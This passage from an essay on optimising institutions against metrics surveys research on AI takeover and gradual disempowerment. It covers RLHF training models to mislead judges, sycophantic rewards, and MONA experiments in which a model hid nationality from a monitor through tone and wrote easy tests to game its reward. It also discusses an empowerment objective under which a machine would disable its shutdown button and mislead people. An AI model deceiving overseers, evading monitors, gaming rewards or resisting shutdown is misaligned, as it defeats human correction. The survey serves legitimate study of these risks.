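A police force might aim to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first it does this by preventing crime, but later it finds that hiding its failures and discouraging complaints works better. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Investors would still own companies and voters would still elect governments, but neither would have much effect on where society was heading.

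The first four steps extend Goodhart's law, and the argument depends most on the fifth. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson doubts that the errors would stay hidden. A system that controls traffic lights might keep cars driving in circles so that they don't count as stuck in a jam. It would have to cause several public outcries before it learned to fail in ways nobody noticed, and people would become more cautious about such systems in the meantime. He expects the result to be no worse than modern capitalism.

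That seems right about traffic, because drivers can tell that they are going in circles. The fifth step is more plausible when the measure is people's own opinion. If a police force gets very good at making residents feel safe, it has reassured the same people who ought to notice that crime is rising. The hospital's survival figure is more like the traffic case, since patients who can't walk will know it regardless of the figure. If the hospital aimed at patients' reported satisfaction instead, it could raise the score by lowering their expectations of recovery.

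Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the same discussion: a society halfway to losing control wouldn't stay there. If people had AI that mostly did what they wanted, they would use it to build better AI and to undo earlier damage, such as manipulation by social media sites that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that his account was misleading about time, since the slow stage might last only about a year before a takeover by force. He had concentrated on that stage because he thought it was the last one at which people could still change the outcome. He also thought people would probably avoid the catastrophe.

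The second part of his post is about AI systems that seek influence. Such systems would behave well in training because doing so helps them gain influence, and might stop once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. A general might then give an order that automated forces ignore. People would have lost control over decisions as well as ends. Unlike the failure in the first part, this one depends on the systems themselves seeking influence.

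### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote, choose what to buy and decide what to watch, and partly because these systems need people. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars can't ignore them for long.

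As AI becomes able to do more of this work better or more cheaply, employers and officials use it in place of people, and those who hold back lose out to competitors. Each replacement makes an institution a little less dependent on people, so it has less reason to serve them and they have fewer ways to influence it. The losses also spread, because economic power affects politics and culture, which affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, without any sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system. Better measures wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because the people with the power to choose them might have little need to please anyone else.

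The historical evidence for this argument about incentives is mixed. Some political scientists think that governments with large oil revenues listen less to their citizens because they depend less on taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. So institutions can keep serving people whose work they don't need if the rules are strong enough. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people still enforce those rules. In Norway, human officials count the votes and human soldiers obey the winner, but their argument is about a future in which AI does those jobs too.

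*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The objection is fair, because people notice when they lose their jobs and influence, and they might interrupt that progress by striking, rioting or electing a government that restricts AI. To answer it, defenders of these accounts have to show that such interruptions would come too late or achieve too little, as a general strike would if the economy no longer needed the strikers.

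Shulman's objection also applies here. If everyone had an AI that faithfully served them, they could ask it whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. This would help people who still had some power. If a worker's AI correctly told her that her employer no longer needed her, she would understand her situation better, but she wouldn't be any harder to replace. Voters are in a stronger position, because they could act on the warning together while their votes still counted.

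### A million and a half conversations

These arguments are about the future, and there is little evidence for or against them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs in how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrub. It might pressure her into ranking economic growth above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might send the council a letter it wrote that doesn't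 express her view. The second case is closest to losing control over ends. Deskilling counts as disempowerment only if it leads to one of these three problems.

The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One model discarded the plainly irrelevant ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort value judgements if the user systematically hands over moral decisions to the chatbot.

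Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. In some of these, Claude emphatically confirmed users' belief that a conspiracy was persecuting them. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged.

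Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user returning to say that a message she had sent "wasn't me". They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but no distorted value judgements. They consider these figures a lower bound, because people may not notice the harm or may never tell the chatbot about it.

The ratings could also be too high. They were within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. People also took bad relationship advice from friends and horoscopes before chatbots existed. The study doesn't compare Claude with other sources of advice, so we don't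 know whether it makes people more or less likely to act against their own values.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This finding is more relevant to Christiano's argument, because approval is easy to measure and developers have often used human feedback to train chatbots. A company that optimised for approval could therefore weaken users' control over their own values while they said they were pleased. The study doesn't show that this has happened. Such conversations became more common in the same data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

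Sharma and colleagues suggest that cases like these might add up as people who work with AI compete with people who don't, which will probably happen before AI competes with people directly. If the people using AI produce more but their work reflects their values less well, important work will gradually stop expressing what people care about. The conversations can't test this, because each transcript records one person on one occasion. It can't show whether her values changed over the following year, or whether companies or governments have become less responsive to the public. The low rates in private chats therefore don't show how much influence people have lost over institutions, and high rates wouldn't either.

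Better evidence would come from comparing how often hospitals, schools and tax offices change their aims when the public objects, before and after they come to rely heavily on AI. Researchers would need to separate changes of aim from changes of method, since a hospital that answers every complaint by improving its survival rate hasn't reconsidered its aim. At the hospital with the closed physiotherapy unit, the test would be whether complaints from patients who can no longer walk can get the board to reopen the unit and accept a slightly lower survival rate. If they can, people there still control what the hospital is for, even if nobody knows how A chooses its drugs.

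## Whether understanding and control can be added to the metric

A board that regrets closing its physiotherapy unit can start recording how far patients walk and add that to the survival figure. It could try the same remedy for everything else the hospital has lost through System A. If doctors' understanding matters, the board can test it, score it, and choose the system that does best on survival and understanding together. According to Claim 6, this doesn't make up for the loss. Claim 6 is hard to defend, because someone who likes metrics can agree that understanding and control are valuable and ask how valuable they are.

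### A price for understanding

Suppose the hospital examines the doctors who work with each system and scores their understanding of its treatment choices out of 100. Doctors using A score 20, and doctors using B score 80. The board then ranks the systems by

survival + λ × understanding,

where survival is the number of patients in every hundred who live and λ is the weight the board puts on a point of understanding. A gets 94 + 20λ and B gets 92 + 80λ, so B wins once 60λ is more than 2, which means once λ is more than 1/30. At exactly 1/30, the board treats 30 points of understanding as worth one life in every hundred patients. That may sound cold, but a board that picks B has accepted two more deaths in every hundred for 60 points of understanding, whether or not it writes the sum down.

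Now suppose A's maker learns the formula and builds System D. It chooses the same drugs as A and is just as opaque, but it also writes a fluent summary of the arguments for each choice. Doctors who have read the summaries score 85 in the examination. The summaries have nothing to do with how the system chose, so the doctors' real understanding is still 20. The table also includes System C, the readable system as good as A that the hospital might find if it searched.

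| System | Survivors per 100 | Real understanding | Measured understanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 20 | 20 | 94 + 20λ |
| B | 92 | 80 | 80 | 92 + 80λ |
| C | 94 | 80 | 80 | 94 + 80λ |
| D | 94 | 20 | 85 | 94 + 85λ |

D beats A and B for every positive λ. It also beats C, so a hospital that had found C, exactly the system it wanted, would reject it in favour of D, which only imitates C.

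Giving understanding more weight doesn't help. If the board raises λ to 1/10, A gets 96 and B gets 100. A version of D that saves 91 patients but scores 95 on measured understanding gets 100.5 and wins. Three more patients in every hundred would die than under A, and the doctors would understand no more than before.

All this assumes that the examination can be fooled. A better one might require doctors to work out the treatment for an unfamiliar patient, which is harder to do after only reading a persuasive summary. Zhu and colleagues suggest tests of this kind, but warn that rehearsed answers may still pass for understanding. If they do, and a point of real understanding costs £50,000 to produce while a point of apparent understanding costs £10,000, a maker who is paid for measured points will produce the apparent kind, whatever the value of λ.

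### Training on approval

Developers have long trained chatbots on human approval, a measure that a chatbot can raise by persuading people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained to predict people's ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes a model better or only more convincing.

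The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers had 35 experienced readers judge the answers in three minutes each, and ten students judge the programs in ten minutes each. The students could run the programs on their own test cases.

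Training raised approval of the answers by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and approval of the programs by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In one condition, the readers' judgements after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

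The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their wrong programs were also more tangled. One passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the errors they missed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often, so the fault lay mostly in the reward.

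The experiment used small models and judges who had little time. The researchers never trained the programming model on human ratings. They rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, which they chose because students tended to check programs with a few simple cases. The experiment is good evidence about quick approval of work that takes a long time to check, but weaker evidence about examiners who have a week. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit, so patient readers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

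A commercial product soon had a similar problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its automated evaluations and trials with users had looked good.

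One remedy is to ask for approval later. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings given after a simulation of what would happen if the user took the advice. In a user study, people achieved their goals more often with these chatbots than with ones trained on immediate approval. If the hospital asked doctors to rate D's summaries only after using them to treat ten more patients, it would probably learn more about the summaries.

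### Rewarding steps that people can judge

Another remedy is to reward each step instead of the final result. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to mark individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a checker on the marks. Choosing from many solutions to each test problem, the checker picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a checker trained only on whether final answers were right. So judging the steps doesn't always reduce accuracy, and may improve it.

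Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the idea to systems that take several actions in a row. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action that maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for this action, the other terms are rewards for later actions, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts them. MONA trains it to maximise only r₁ + a, where a is an overseer's judgement, made before anyone sees the consequences, of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that pays off three steps later.

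One test used invented loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, then rejected the applications it had described doubtfully. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

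In a second experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. It received a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA received less reward but wrote better programs. A third experiment, with a simulated robot that could block the camera monitoring it, gave a similar result.

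In these experiments, other programs judged the steps instead of human overseers, and the two tasks with language models had only two steps each. MONA can also keep a system from learning good actions that overseers would not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move under MONA, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. If A saves its two extra patients by doing things that doctors would have rejected, a version trained with MONA would not save them. MONA is therefore better suited to building something like B than to making A acceptable.

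MONA doesn't stop D either. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to convince the overseer that an action will turn out well, and a persuasive summary does that in a single step. They also found that approval has to be independent of results, because the smuggling of nationality came back when they based approval on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide. Liang's remedy for flattery is to show raters the consequences, or at least a simulation of them, which MONA rules out. Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to leave the consequences out and deal with flattery in some other way, but they don't claim to have a method for doing so.

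### Rewarding what people learn

The hospital could measure what its doctors can do alone instead of using approval. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that chooses how to help someone with each decision. It can recommend an answer and explain it, give only the explanation, or wait until the person asks. The researchers gave 142 people randomly selected kinds of help as they chose exercise for fictitious patients, and used records of those choices to work out which help to give to whom. One version of the program maximised accuracy during the task, another maximised scores on questions that people answered afterwards, and a third combined the two.

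They tested the results on 316 people and then on 964. Both times, people who used the version built for accuracy made significantly better decisions than people with other kinds of help, and sometimes did better than either people or the AI alone. The version built for learning had much less effect. People learned significantly more from it than from the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they don't much enjoy hard thinking. Zhu and colleagues, citing a version of the study published in 2026, also describe the gains in learning as less consistent.

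A score on unaided questions is a much better measure than approval because it is hard to raise without teaching people something, and nobody was gaming it here. The trouble was that the program got a clear signal about accuracy after every decision but only one weak signal about learning, at the end. Also, none of the kinds of help it could give reliably taught people much. If the hospital put both learning and survival in one formula, the system would improve whichever was easier to improve, usually survival.

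Experiments by Krzysztof Gajos and his colleagues support the claim that engineers can include people's skills in the objective, and that doing so sometimes improves learning a little. Even a small gain is evidence against claim 6 in its simplest form. The results don't go as far as Gajos's conclusion, quoted by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), that "as respectable engineers, we can optimize for human happiness."

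### Rewarding people's power

Control seems even harder to measure than learning, but Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a way. Their machine doesn't try to guess what people want. It tries to keep as many goals as possible within their reach. For each goal that a person might have, it estimates the probability *p* that she would achieve it. Her power, in bits, is

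log₂ (sum of *p*² over all the goals).

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone with only an even chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options.

The machine combines people by adding up 2 to the power of minus each person's bits, and it tries to make the total small. Two people with 1 bit each give ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one person's last choice leaves her with 0 bits and a term of 1, so the total will be above 1 however much power the other person gains. The machine therefore won't trade one person's last choice for one other person's gain, but it may trade it for gains to two others. Three people with 1 bit each give 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the others rise to 3, the total falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the machine counts as an improvement.

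Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove a general version. A parameter ξ multiplies the bits, and gains to *k* others who also start with 1 bit cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last choice if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one patient against gains to 5,000 others, ξ would have to be about 12.3. A designer can choose that number but has to defend it, just as the board has to defend λ.

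The test of the 2025 version put a simulated robot on a grid with one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple simulated world.

Heitzig and Potham also work out what such a machine would do in other simple situations, and some of the results are awkward. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would end its help to people for good. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not if it estimated that people depended on it too much. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to coordinate. Disabling a button or misleading people would raise the score for human power by taking some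 control away from people. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when total power rises, but someone who tries to use a disabled button may disagree.

The score also counts what people can do with the machine's help. A patient who could get anything she wanted from an obedient system, and nothing without it, would count as powerful. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume that it may one day start to behave randomly or work against people's power, which would give it a reason to reduce their dependence on it. They also expect their metrics to miss important aspects of power, so their machine favours high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest. This limits the damage from an omission but doesn't remove it.

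### Weights, minimums and exclusions

The board could set a minimum for understanding instead of putting it into a sum. For instance, it could consider only systems with an understanding score of at least 60 and pick the one with the best survival. Or it could keep some decisions out of the optimisation, so that no system is rewarded for how they turn out.

If the value is given a weight, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. With λ at 1/20, B beats A by 96 to 95, but if engineers improve A until 97 patients in every hundred survive, A wins by 98 to 96. With a minimum of 60, the hospital would stay with B even though five more patients in every hundred would die. A minimum seems too rigid for doctors' understanding but right for a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion, because the hospital shouldn't be able to override her refusal by pointing to enough extra survivors elsewhere.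 Heitzig and Potham's formula falls between the two, since it lets only a very large gain elsewhere outweigh the loss of the last bit of a person's power.

D has the highest sum, and it also easily meets the minimum. But a minimum at least removes the reason to push the measured score from 60 to 85. The board can also define the minimum as something people do instead of as a score. For example, it could require every doctor to write down her own choice before she sees the system's, which no summary can do for her. But minimums can conflict. Heitzig and Potham consider requiring that people's total power never fall, and note that this may leave the machine with no permitted action.

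An exclusion deals with D more directly. If the hospital withholds the examination results from A's engineers, as it could with the figures on walking, and doesn't base payment on them, the engineers have no reason to write summaries that raise those results. But then nothing pushes understanding up, and A's doctors may stay at 20. Exclusions are also incomplete. A supplier that wants its contract renewed will try to impress the board, and if the board keeps the suppliers that impress it most, it is selecting for persuasion even if no engineer trained a model on its votes.

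Keeping a decision out of the optimisation can also leave everyone less satisfied, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970. In his example, two men have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, and failing that would like to read it himself. If each man decides about his own reading, the prude refuses the book and the other man reads it, though both would have preferred that the prude read it. A program that maximised their satisfaction would make the prude read the novel, and most people would think that the choice should be left to him.

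Some decision always has to stay outside the metric, because somebody must choose λ, the minimum or the examination. If the board let a program choose λ, the program would need a measure of which values of λ are better, and somebody would have to choose that measure. But it doesn't follow that patients or citizens must make the choice, or that anyone must make it more than once. A founder could set λ permanently on the first day.

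### Self-government as a quantity

People who value self-government usually also want those affected to be able to keep revising the aims, and it is doubtful that maximising a score can promote this. Suppose a program rates the town with the flood wall on turnout, how much voters know and how satisfied they are with the result. The program finds that all three improve if it chooses the question on the ballot. The town's score rises, but the townspeople no longer decide what to vote on, which was part of governing themselves.

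Adding control to the metric also raises a problem about aggregation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick distinguished a goal of minimising violations of rights from a constraint against committing them. Suppose an official could ensure free elections in ten towns by cancelling one in an eleventh. She should cancel it if self-government is a quantity to be maximised, but not if it is a constraint on how she may treat people. If it is a constraint, the people of the eleventh town can complain that she sacrificed their vote to secure other people's. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the difference between promoting a value and honouring it.

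Consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their outcomes are, can give a good answer to the first problem by counting who made a decision as part of the outcome. They can rank a history in which a town chose its flood wall above one in which someone else chose the same wall for it. On this view, the program that picked the ballot question was using a bad measure of self-government. A better measure would have to capture who really decided, which is much harder to record than turnout.

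They also deny that people must always aim at what they want to maximise. In 1984 the philosopher Peter Railton described a consequentialist husband who doesn't calculate the consequences when his wife needs him, because a marriage run on calculation would be worse for both of them. In the same way, officials who never cancel elections will probably protect more elections than officials who cancel one whenever they calculate that doing so would protect more. The calculations will sometimes be wrong, and officials have their own reasons for wanting to believe them. A consequentialist can therefore support minimums and exclusions, and can object to including self-government in a machine's metric because she expects its inclusion to produce less self-government.

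In the remaining case, the figures are certain, and the consequentialist would cancel the eleventh town's election. She could add that the people of the other ten towns have votes too, and that an official who refuses is putting her own clear conscience ahead of their interests. Defenders of constraints would say that cancelling the election still wrongs the people of the eleventh town. I don't think either side can prove the other mistaken, but claim 6 means something different to each. The consequentialist takes it as a prediction that the measures will fail, which a good enough measure would refute, while the defender of constraints thinks it would hold even with a perfect measure.

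The hospital's board can act without settling this. On either view, it has reason to keep its suppliers from controlling the choice of λ or the doctors' examination. The two views would lead to different decisions only if someone could show, beyond reasonable doubt, that a program would choose the hospital's aims better than its patients and staff would, even by their own standards, including the value they place on choosing for themselves.
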